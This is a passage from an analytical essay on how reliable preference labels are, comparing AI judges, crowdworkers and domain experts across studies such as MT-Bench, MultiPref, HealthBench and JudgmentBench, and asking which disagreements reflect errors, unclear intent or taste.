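The same team looked for mistakes in ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Most of this data didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the response alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" responses a rating that low only 6% of the time.

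That 6% gives a rough idea of how often a second opinion changes a label without AI help, which the MT-Bench procedure couldn't show. But it can't be compared directly with the 24%, because the contractors with critiques saw only responses that CriticGPT had flagged. Suppose it flagged a quarter of all responses, including every one that an unaided contractor would have marked down. Unaided contractors would then also have marked down 6 / 25 = 24% of the flagged responses. CriticGPT would still have helped find bad labels, but its arguments wouldn't have changed anyone's mind.

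In the task closest to preference labeling, contractors had 20 minutes to choose which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Seeing an AI critique of each solution didn't significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues think the critic, an early GPT-4-sized model, couldn't find the bugs. Newer models are much better at judging code, so repeating the experiment might well show a benefit.

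### What a changed vote is worth

If one of the two responses is right, the chance that a changed vote was wrong in the first place is

ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

The table applies this formula using the rates from the medical experiment. It also gives the chance that a vote was wrong if the annotator kept it.

| Judge is right in this share of disputes | First vote was wrong, if changed | First vote was wrong, if kept |
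|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 23% |
| 50% | 78% | 41% |
| 70% | 89% | 62% |

If annotators simply deferred to the judge, all three figures in each row would be the same, and a changed vote would be no evidence of whether the original vote was right. At the medical rates, a changed vote is fairly strong evidence that the original was a mistake. An unchanged vote is weaker evidence that the original was right, because most participants with a wrong answer didn't correct it even when the AI was right.

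We can't be confident that the medical rates apply to MT-Bench. Rearranging the earlier formula gives r = (0.34 − b) / (a − b). With the medical rates, GPT-4 would have been right in 91% of the disputes. If the labellers were more easily persuaded, with a at 0.5 and b at 0.2, the figure would be 47%. Zheng and colleagues could have narrowed this range by including some pairs with known answers and showing labellers arguments for the wrong response. Another problem is that many MT-Bench questions ask for creative writing or role-play, where a changed vote may only mean that the labeller had no strong preference.

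A changed vote is much better evidence when the annotator can name the mistake that changed their mind, such as a missed instruction or a false date. Someone else can then check the mistake without relying on the annotator or the judge. Researchers need to keep the original vote, because the revised one is no longer independent of the judge.

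## Do experts supply the ground truth?

Researchers often treat an expert's label as correct because a specialist can recognise mistakes that crowdworkers and AI judges miss. That makes sense when other specialists can confirm the mistake, but two experts often agree only 70% to 75% of the time on which response is better overall. In one dataset of more than 10,000 comparisons, they agreed on half.

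### What specialists notice

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten registered dietitians (averaging about 10 years' experience) and ten clinical psychologists (about 15 years) to compare responses by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each group judged 25 pairs in its own field and explained its choices. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, and so did ten lay people per field from the platform Prolific.

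The explanations make a good case for using experts. One dietitian rejected a response because it misleadingly claimed that carbohydrates alone raise a health risk. Another thought a response to someone with diabetes should stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called a response harmful because it gave the user a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked problems like these and justified its choices by repeating details from the responses.

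| Agreement on the better response | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and the experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and the experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and the lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and the lay people | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 agreed more with lay people than with experts. GPT-4's agreement rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that the researchers compared it with one pooled choice for each of the 25 pairs of responses. If so, GPT-4 agreed with lay people on four more pairs than with experts in dietetics and five more in mental health, and telling it to act as an expert changed its agreement with the experts by one pair in each field. Szymanski and colleagues report the gap between lay people and experts as highly significant, but 25 pairs are too few to measure it precisely.

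Also, some of the experts' reasons were professional opinions rather than corrections of fact. One psychologist liked a response for being short, since too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Another praised a different response for being thorough. Both opinions are sensible, and a colleague could reject either without making a mistake.

### Two experts, two crowdworkers

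MultiPref allows a much larger comparison of experts with crowdworkers. Miranda and colleagues released this dataset in 2024 with a method for deciding which response pairs to send to people and which to an AI judge. The dataset has 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened domain experts labelled each pair on a five-point scale. Miranda's team assumed that annotators within a group did not vary, and left others to test that assumption.

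*Whose Gold?*, an August 2026 re-analysis by the independent researcher Anik Jha, tested this claim and found it false. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons, and the two crowdworkers seem to have been about as consistent. On 27.6% of comparisons, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, so when the experts agreed, the crowdworkers also agreed with each other about 55% of the time.

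Jha doesn't describe how Miranda's team screened the experts, whom the MultiPref paper calls "expert crowdworkers". They may have had much less experience than the dietitians and psychologists, so their disagreements are weak evidence about senior professionals.

Each group had only two annotators, so there was no majority when they disagreed. The main analysis therefore uses the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. Experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group called a tie while the other picked a winner.

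The results change a great deal if the analysis includes split pairs, because someone has to decide what label a split produces.

| Treatment of a split pair | Experts and crowd gave different labels | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the comparison out | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Call every split a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Choose B if either annotator did, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Choose A if either annotator did, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% |
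| Choose A if either annotator did, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |

The 9.2% and the 2.5% refer to the same roughly 265 comparisons, first as a share of 2,885 and then as a share of 10,461. The number is the same because, if every split within a group counts as a tie, two groups can choose opposite winners only when each was unanimous.

The 29.8% comes mostly from the tie-breaking rule. Labels in MultiPref favour B over A by 1.78 to 1. If both crowdworkers and one expert choose B while the other expert chooses A, a rule that breaks ties in favour of A counts the experts' split as a win for A. The two groups then appear to contradict each other, although three of the four people chose B.

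Jha calls 9.2% a lower bound because unanimous comparisons are probably easier than the rest. That is plausible, but on the harder comparisons it isn't clear that either group has a preference that the other could contradict.

The same paper compares two groups of experts, using 246 sets of MT-Bench votes in which each group was unanimous. The benchmark's authors and its recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref disagreed at similar rates. The questions and models were different, but the similarity suggests that much of the gap between experts and crowdworkers could appear between any two small groups of people.

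Few of these differences affected the ranking of the models. Expert and crowd labels put MultiPref's six models in the same order under every rule in the table except the one that favours A first and a tie second. However, Jha estimates that changing the annotator group would reorder a six-model ranking about 28% of the time, and a ranking of ten evenly spaced models 86% of the time.

### Do AI judges side with the crowd?

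Jha also had three open-weight models judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons in both orders. The agreement rates below cover only the comparisons on which a judge gave consistent answers.

| Judge | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowd | Reversed its verdict when the order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

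All three judges were closer to the crowd, but they are modest models that ran on a single workstation, and none agreed with either group much more than half the time. The judge that leaned most towards the crowd was also the most easily affected by the order of the responses. When Jha included the inconsistent verdicts, the gap shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges it was no longer clearly different from zero.

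Changing only one judge's answer format had a much larger effect, since its verdicts in the two formats matched on just 47.2% of 500 comparisons. The results are therefore some evidence that small open models lean towards the crowd. They provide little evidence about the strongest judges of 2026, which rarely change their verdicts when the responses swap places.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern across a wider range of tasks. The researchers tested 11 models on 20 existing datasets of human judgments. Where people had given graded scores, every model's scores correlated more closely with non-experts' scores than with experts'. The researchers speculate that non-experts may rely more on surface features that models also pick up.

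However, the experts and non-experts had mostly judged different things. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.66 with non-experts' ratings of whether a reply fitted a telephone conversation, and at 0.22 with expert ratings of English–German translations from 2023. On translations between the same languages from 2020, its scores correlated at 0.63 with the human ratings. Since the correlation varied that much between two sets of translations, the choice of datasets could easily explain the average gap between experts and non-experts.

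Developers often train models on crowd preferences, which could explain any lean towards the crowd among AI judges. Szymanski and Jha suggest this explanation, but neither tested it. Even if the lean is real, it is an error only on comparisons where the experts are right and the crowd is wrong.

### Professionals and automated graders

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) gives the broadest comparison of professionals with an AI judge. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and range from legal documents to engineering designs. The professionals who created them needed at least four years' experience, averaged 14, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Other professionals in each occupation then compared work by people with work by AI models, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

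Two professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and a grader built on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because the scoring gives half credit when one side declares a tie and the other picks a winner. A grader that called everything a tie would score at least 50%.

As with the MT-Bench votes, a judge that always picked the more popular work could agree with professionals more often than they agree with each other. If there are no ties and professionals choose independently, the calculation used for the proof graders implies that each professional picked the more popular work about 82% of the time and the GPT-5 grader about 74%. If popularity among professionals is the standard, the grader was therefore about eight points behind a typical professional, compared with the published gap of five. The grader also agreed less with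 people when it assessed work by OpenAI's stronger models, which could mean it favoured work resembling its own.

Medical experts have similar trouble agreeing. In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians decided whether a chatbot's response met a specific criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Nearly every case had exactly two graders, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, two physicians would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.36. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians roughly as often as they agreed with one another.

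Missing or unclear information contributed more to disagreement among physicians than unusually strict or lenient individuals did. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Differences between individuals accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

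When the only uncertainty came from gaps in medical knowledge, experts disagreed on 13.4% of cases, almost the same share as when there was no uncertainty. This suggests that not knowing a patient's age or medications can divide experts more than a gap in the research does. Researchers could prevent some disagreements by supplying such details, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

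*JHealthBench-L* (November 2026), a Japanese adaptation of this benchmark, had two physicians judge each case. They agreed on 75.6% of items, with a kappa of 0.51. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own marking schemes for business cases. Two people's scores were within 10 percentage points of each other 46.7% of the time, and automated and human scores were that close 40% of the time. On one case, the human scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

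An AI judge can be closer to the average of two experts than a third expert is. In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) had three people with Swiss law degrees and doctoral training score 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. The experts' scores differed by about two points on average. The AI judge's score was the lowest of those from GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers used the alternative annotator test, which compares each expert and the AI judge with the average of the other two experts. The AI judge was closer than the first expert on 36 of the 50 answers, the second on 34 and the third on 37.

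This is a strong result for models that were already old by late 2026, and the test gave the AI judge no credit for being cheaper. But a good deal of legal expertise had gone into the AI score, because the models marked the answers against solutions written by professors, using a prompt that legally trained researchers had refined in a pilot study. An expert who was consistently stricter or more generous than the other two would also lose in this test, even if they ranked the answers perfectly.

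*SteuerLLM* (2026), on German tax law, is a more extreme example. Three graders with a background in tax law gave the same mark to only 3 of 20 statements. Across a larger set, the automated marks still followed the average human mark fairly closely (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.72). A consistent judge can match the average this well without finding legal mistakes that the whole panel missed.

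### What lawyers recover when they compare answers

Experts' judgments can also vary greatly depending on how researchers ask for them. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, to assess answers to 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as analysing a deposition or revising an indemnity clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers under instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and depth of analysis.

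For each task, a lawyer either compared the three answers in pairs or scored each one against a detailed rubric that other legal experts had written.

| Result | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Higher-level answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per assessment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the lawyers' pooled judgments put the three levels in the intended order, and −1 means they reversed it. Individual lawyers chose the higher-level answer only two thirds of the time, but the pairwise figure can be as high as 0.908 because it pools about 17 votes for each pair of levels in each task. If each vote independently has a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, the majority of 17 will favour it about 93% of the time.

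A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers only 66.2% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the answers. The rubrics did badly partly because about three quarters of comparisons on a single criterion ended in ties.

Length makes the 0.908 much harder to interpret. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so anyone who always chose the longer answer would have recovered the intended order better than the lawyers did. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the lower-level answers so that each was longer than the excellent one by roughly as much as it had been shorter. In 300 new choices by twelve of the original lawyers, the excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

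The researchers separate the effect of length, L, from everything else that favoured the excellent answer, Q. If reversing the lengths reverses L and leaves Q unchanged, then

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

so L is 13.3 percentage points and Q is 7.0. On this assumption, about 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage was associated with length. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval for the remaining share running from about 6% to 57%.

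The lawyers may have been biased towards long answers, in which case pooling many experts preserved a systematic error. Or the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis, in which case they were better than their "intermediate" or "good" labels implied, and the intended order was no longer right. Either way, the 0.908 measures how well the lawyers' judgments matched the instructions given to Claude, which is not quite the same as how well they recognised good legal work.

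*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, an October 2026 review, adds that Claude's instructions improved every quality at once. Real legal answers often differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric is designed to detect that difference. The review also points out that nobody had validated these rubrics on graded answers. The results are a good reason to collect pairwise choices from experts, but not to assume they are correct.

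AI judges also recovered the intended order better when comparing pairs. But GPT-5.4's pairwise ordering had a correlation of 0.375 with the lawyers' ordering, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's had 0.611. With three levels per task, swapping two neighbouring levels lowers a correlation from 1 to 0.5, so the difference between the two models may not mean much.

### When expertise settles a dispute

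Experts agree almost perfectly when the question is specific enough. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, human raters gave the same pass or fail verdict 99.8% of the time, and an AI grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. The criteria specified particular computed values, required fields and formatting. Much of the expertise had gone into writing these criteria, so grading was mostly a matter of checking whether the work met them.

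An expert can settle a disputed preference label by identifying an error that another specialist can confirm. A lawyer might show that a response cites a statute that doesn't exist, or a dietitian might show that a meal plan includes an allergen the user mentioned. If the AI judge or a crowdworker praised that response for accuracy, that judgment was wrong, no matter how many people liked the response.

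An expert who finds a response too long, too blunt or not cautious enough is giving an opinion. It may be well informed, especially if the expert knows how clients or patients usually react. But professional training doesn't produce a single right answer to such questions. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators often disagree about length, formatting and refusals.

Many disputes involve both facts and opinions. Two lawyers may agree that response A misreads a clause and response B overlooks a deadline, yet disagree about which mistake is worse. Their expertise lets them identify the mistakes, but the choice between A and B still depends on how much weight each lawyer gives each mistake, unless the guidelines or the client's situation determine which is worse.

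*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that experts' judgments are harder to reproduce when they depend on more than the text. Nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry scored business proposals, and the researchers adapted a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each expert. The model gave the expert's exact score about 36% of the time for technical validity and 33% for specificity, but only 10% for competitive advantage and 4% for innovativeness.

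Giving the model an expert's written criteria made it less accurate for seven of the nine experts. The experts may have relied on judgments they couldn't fully put into words, or afterward given reasons that differed from the ones they had used. The small model may also have been bad at using the criteria, so a stronger one could do better.

Experts can also change their minds. When the researchers asked experts to rescore some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same and the rest moved by one point. The reported percentages are multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small. Borgohain and Mariathas cite stronger evidence from pathology, where specialists who reread biopsies with borderline abnormal cells gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

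### What an expert panel needs to report

A reader can't judge an expert label without knowing the expert's qualifications. Those qualifications need to match the items, because a family doctor may judge advice about a cough better than advice about eye surgery. The number of experts per item also matters, since two experts who disagree leave no majority, and a larger panel reduces random error.

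Researchers also need to report how they handled ties and how often the experts agreed before any discussion, corrected for chance. An agreement rate calculated after discussion mainly shows that the experts reached a decision.

A fair comparison between experts and an AI judge must exclude each expert's own vote from the labels used to score that expert. In *JHealthBench-L*, the two physicians' agreement with each other had a balanced F1 score of 0.756, but each scored 0.858 or higher against the final labels, which their own votes had helped determine. A judge that scored 0.80 against the final labels would look worse than either physician if the physicians were scored against those same labels, but better if they were scored against each other.

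*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a panel that avoids this problem. Three senior physicians who had not written the criteria assessed 159 responses without seeing one another's decisions or the AI grader's. The researchers scored each physician against the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed.

The benchmark's rule for accepting the AI grader was less demanding. The grader could pass if its confidence interval included the physicians' average score, which is more likely with a small sample because the interval is wider. A panel study should therefore report the difference between the judge's and the experts' scores as well as whether the judge passed.

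Finally, researchers should publish each expert's labels and ask experts to name any factual error that decided their choice. Jha could not include the preference dataset HelpSteer2 in the re-analysis because it provides only combined scores. With this information, others can check the factual claims and see how much of the remaining disagreement is a matter of opinion.

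## Which disagreements are about intent or taste?

Some disagreements are about intent, and only the person who wrote the prompt knows the right answer. If that person wanted a one-line answer and the judge chose an essay, the judge made a mistake, even though nobody could prove it from the text. Other disagreements are about taste and have no right answer, because reasonable people want different things from a response. Neither label is a mistake if, for example, half of the people asking that question would want the essay.

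### A prompt with a purpose behind it

*Diverging Preferences* includes the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response introduces itself as a server designed to be robust and scalable. The other shows a database command prompt and asks what to do next. The study classifies the task as underspecified, meaning both responses are valid readings of it. But most people who type that sentence presumably want to try out commands, and the first response is useless to them. A judge that prefers it for its fuller description has misunderstood the request.

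Counting such mistakes requires labels from the people who wrote the prompts. Chatbot Arena has millions of these, but users vote by clicking one of four buttons and don't give a reason. The votes can show that a judge and a user disagreed, but not whether the judge overlooked the tone the user wanted, an unstated length limit or how the user planned to use the response.

If judges often miss what people want, they should do best where nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. *DualEval* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It tested how often two reward models predicted the winner of Arena comparisons, excluding ties. The better model was right on 87.5% of 120 mathematics comparisons and 74.2% of 376 general ones, but only 73.9% of code comparisons, even though people can also check code. Reward models may be worse at judging code, or programmers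 may care about things that a test doesn't measure, such as how much of their program the response rewrote.

An AI judge can misread whether a user wants a clarifying question or an immediate answer. Under the judge's instructions for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult Arena prompts, asking for more information when a prompt is ambiguous counts as more helpful than answering on assumptions. *EnGRICH* (2026) reproduces these instructions. A user who would rather get a quick guess and correct it will vote the other way. On a different benchmark, *Diverging Preferences* found that AI judges unduly penalised models for asking clarifying questions, which goes against the preference of a user who wants to be asked.

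Telling the judge to consider intent has limited benefit because the judge still has to guess the user's goals from the prompt. For example, *PReMISE* (2026) lists ten criteria for judging Arena-Expert-5K, a set of Arena comparisons, and one is consistency with the user's goals and expected depth.

A better test is to add the purpose to the prompt, for example "I want to practise database commands", and collect the labels again. If the judge and the annotators now agree, the dispute was about missing information. If they still differ, it is probably about taste. Physicians in HealthBench disagreed more when a conversation lacked context, which suggests that adding the purpose would shrink many disputes.

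### Good at correctness, worse at predicting votes

The strongest AI judges now score above 90% on benchmarks of correctness but match human preferences much less often. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested the same judges on both kinds of data. The scores below leave out ties, which may be why Gemini's JudgeBench score is higher than the 87.4% in the JEV study.

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | MT-Bench votes |
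|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 95.6% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.1% | 92.1% | 84.5% |

DeepSeek is 17 points behind Gemini on JudgeBench but level with it on the MT-Bench votes, so the ability to find the correct answer doesn't seem to limit agreement with those votes.

Variation among the voters is a likely explanation. Zheng and colleagues found that two MT-Bench labellers agreed 81% of the time, excluding ties. At that rate, even a judge that always picked the more popular response would match a single labeller only about 89% of the time. All three judges are within five percentage points of that.

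Agreement is lower on recent Arena votes. In English text comparisons from 2026, when twelve models unanimously preferred one response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Judges also have trouble predicting specialists' preferences. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 active researchers compared research proposals without knowing which system had written them. Fourteen AI judges scored between 59.5% and 72.6% at predicting which proposal the researchers thought better overall. They did worst on feasibility, where only three judges exceeded 60%.

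### How much of the gap is noise?

Suppose that in each Arena comparison most users would prefer one response, and let v be the chance that a single voter picks it. Let j be the chance that the twelve judges picked it when they were unanimous. If the voter's departures from the popular choice are independent of the judges' mistakes, then

jv + (1 − j)(1 − v) = 0.606

| Voter picks the popular response (v) | Two voters would agree | Unanimous judges pick the popular response (j) |
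|---|---|---|
| 61% | 52% | 100% |
| 70% | 58% | 77% |
| 80% | 68% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% | 63% |

Noisy votes could explain the whole gap only if two users who saw the same pair would agree barely more often than chance. That seems too low, but the 70% row is plausible for closely matched models. In *ReFigBench* (2026), where people compared computer-made reconstructions of scientific figures, two annotators agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs they shared. The AI judge matched individual annotators 72.4% of the time, which is about as well as any judge could do if the annotators were that inconsistent. But the 72.4% excludes ties and the 59.1% may include them, so the annotators may be more consistent than 59.1% suggests.

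If v is 70%, a judge that always picked the popular choice would still disagree with 30% of votes. The unanimous judges disagreed with 39.4%, so disagreement among voters would explain about three quarters of that. The rest would be judge error, counting the popular choice as correct. The true share could be quite different, because v is a guess and because Han and Kim, who report the 60.6% agreement rate, don't say how that analysis treated ties. Collecting ten votes on each of a few hundred comparisons would give a much better estimate.

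Also, v covers more than carelessness. A voter who skims and a voter who carefully chooses the less popular style both lower it.

Averaging many votes removes random errors, and Han and Kim's data can show what disagreement remains. Voters had a clear favorite in 23 pairings of chatbots. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked that favorite in 22 of them, though both often disagreed with individual votes. Most of these two judges' disagreements therefore seem to cancel out, as random errors would. On 22 pairings, 25 of their verdicts were enough to reproduce the voters' overall preference reliably, while reaching the same reliability took at least 50 human votes on eight pairings.

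Other judges differed from the voters in a consistent direction. GPT-6 Luna, with its reasoning turned off, reached a clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairings and agreed with the voters on only seven. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ranked the older Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine systems, while the voters ranked it seventh. Random voter mistakes narrow the gap between two systems, but with enough votes they don't reverse the order.

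All five judges also scored Mistral's and Alibaba's models lower than the voters did. The voters may have liked a style that the judges marked down, or missed errors that the judges caught. Some judges also favour their own responses. Arena reports that AI judges prefer them 70% more often than people do.

### Eight judges against one small model

Combining judges won't help if they share a wrong idea of what people like. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMAdBench* on where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer, a question that has little to do with correctness. Each comparison kept the conversation, the answer and the advertised product fixed, and changed only whether the advertisement came before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. They tested every comparison with and without a "Sponsored" label.

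Annotators answered six questions about each pair of positions, including which version read more naturally, which advertisement they would be more likely to click and which version they preferred overall. They could also choose a tie. The researchers measured how often AI judges predicted these answers. They also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on some of the human answers and tested it on conversations it hadn't seen.

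| Predictor | Labelled advertisements | Unlabelled advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Best single frontier judge | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of eight frontier judges | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The majority vote of the eight judges did no better than the best single judge and significantly worse than the trained model, partly because the judges tended to have the same preference. People preferred unlabelled advertisements late in the answer and labelled ones after it. Seven of the eight judges preferred both kinds after the answer, often much more strongly than people did. When preference scores for the four positions are scaled to add up to 1, people's score for placement after the answer is 0.28 for unlabelled advertisements and 0.36 for labelled ones, while Claude Opus 4.6's scores are 0.69 and 0.85.

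Besides having different taste, the judges on average gave inconsistent answers on 31% of comparisons when the versions swapped places. Part of the trained model's gain may also have come from learning how often these annotators called ties.

It is also hard to say how good 55.8% is. The dataset's 18,576 human judgments work out to one per question for each comparison, so they can't show how often two annotators would have agreed. Ai and colleagues found that random halves of the data gave nearly the same average preferences, with a reliability of 0.97 or higher for overall preference, but averages can be stable even when nobody can predict an individual's choice.

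### When neither label is wrong

Another prompt in *Diverging Preferences* asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses what to consider in 356 words, and the other explains in 53 words that it depends on the person. A shopper who doesn't know where to start might want the long response, while someone who has already narrowed down the options might find it tedious. If 60 people in 100 prefer the short one, the split reflects different preferences rather than a mistake by the other 40.

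The researchers looked for the causes of such disagreements in two datasets. MultiPref has four labels per pair, and HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators scoring each response separately. The researchers kept pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, except those where nobody had more than a slight preference. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. After developing a list of causes on 100 examples from each dataset, three of the researchers applied it to 50 new examples from each. They could assign several causes to one disagreement.

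| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals (four categories) | 4% to 20% each | 0% to 4% each |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. That is probably right for many of these pairs, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. They may have missed some factual errors, which can take several minutes to find, whereas a difference in length is obvious. They also agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A disagreement over an unclear task isn't necessarily a matter of taste, because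 the person who wrote the prompt could often have said which reading was right.

Reward models' scores mostly fail to reflect these splits. The researchers trained a reward model on pooled HelpSteer2 labels to predict scores on the dataset's five-point scale. When annotators agreed on a winner, it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average. The gap was still 1.22 when annotators disagreed, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. AI judges also consistently named a winner even when people disagreed.

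### What judges see and what they value

Two judges can notice the same things about a pair of responses and still choose differently. *JudgeProfile* gives an example in which 19 AI judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans, disagreeing about whether specificity or insight mattered more. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer found plan A more insightful.

Across the study's 50,013 pairs, two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of comparisons of individual qualities, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 selected pairs, agreeing on 92.8% of individual qualities but only 57.6% of overall choices.

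The 85.9% average is probably too high, because it counts only comparisons on which both judges gave the same answer in both orders, which leaves out many of the close calls. Agreement was lower on questions of fact when judges chose different winners, so a disagreement that looks like taste may still be about facts. In those cases, judges agreed on which response had the more correct final answer only 66.0% of the time and on which was more factually accurate 64.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

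The right priority also depends on the dataset. More verbose responses tend to win in Nectar, one of the datasets in the study, and to lose in the part of PPE that tests correctness. A judge that always rewards detail will therefore score well on Nectar and poorly on that part of PPE. When the researchers fitted the weight of each quality to a dataset's own labels, average agreement rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. On three datasets where they varied the number of labels, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256 labels.

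### Noise to remove, or information about people?

Many developers treat disagreement as noise, so they take a majority vote or discard the pairs on which annotators disagree most, as in the original public release of HelpSteer2. The best argument for this is that people are inconsistent even with themselves. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students label 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. Each student compared the responses directly and, at another time, rated the same ones one by one.

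Students' ratings implied the same choice as their own direct comparison only 60% of the time, about as often as two students agreed when comparing directly (59%). Most of the changes involved a tie, but on 12% of pairs the student reversed the winner. Two students chose opposite winners on 19% of pairs. If people reverse their own choices this often when the format changes, a good part of that 19% could arise without any difference in taste.

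Discarding disputed pairs raises agreement whether or not the remaining labels are right. In this study, discarding about 13% of the pairs raised kappa for direct comparisons from 0.43 to 0.72. The pairs with the largest disagreements also depended on whether annotators compared responses directly or rated them. The two sets had an overlap score of only 0.25 out of 1, so a filter based on direct comparisons would discard mostly different pairs from one based on ratings.

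Some disagreement is predictable, which is a reason to treat it as information. If people disagreed only through random slips, knowing someone's past choices wouldn't help predict their next one. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 preference judgments from 32 trained annotators. They showed AI models up to eight earlier judgments by one annotator, sometimes with that person's explanations, and asked the models to predict the annotator's next choice. In the best case, accuracy was 9.9 points higher than for a judge without examples, and the explanations helped most.

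Some of that gain may have come from learning the task rather than the person, since any examples show what annotators are looking for. People who often chose "neutral" when judging helpfulness also tended to do so when judging harmlessness, with a correlation of 0.73, which is easier to interpret as a personal habit. Only ten annotators did both tasks, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

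Disagreements can contain both noise and information about what annotators prefer, and which matters more depends on the item. Consistency alone doesn't distinguish them, because an annotator can miscount lists every time, or prefer short answers but sometimes pick a long one by accident. Repeating the question helps separate slips from preferences, although an annotator with a misconception may make the same mistake again.

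### What the label should record

If disagreement is noise, a label needs to record which response won, any error that decided the choice, and the number of independent votes, so that researchers know how much to trust it.

If disagreement is information, the label needs the share of people who chose each option and how strongly they felt. In the standard model for training on preferences, called Bradley–Terry, each response has a score r and

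P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

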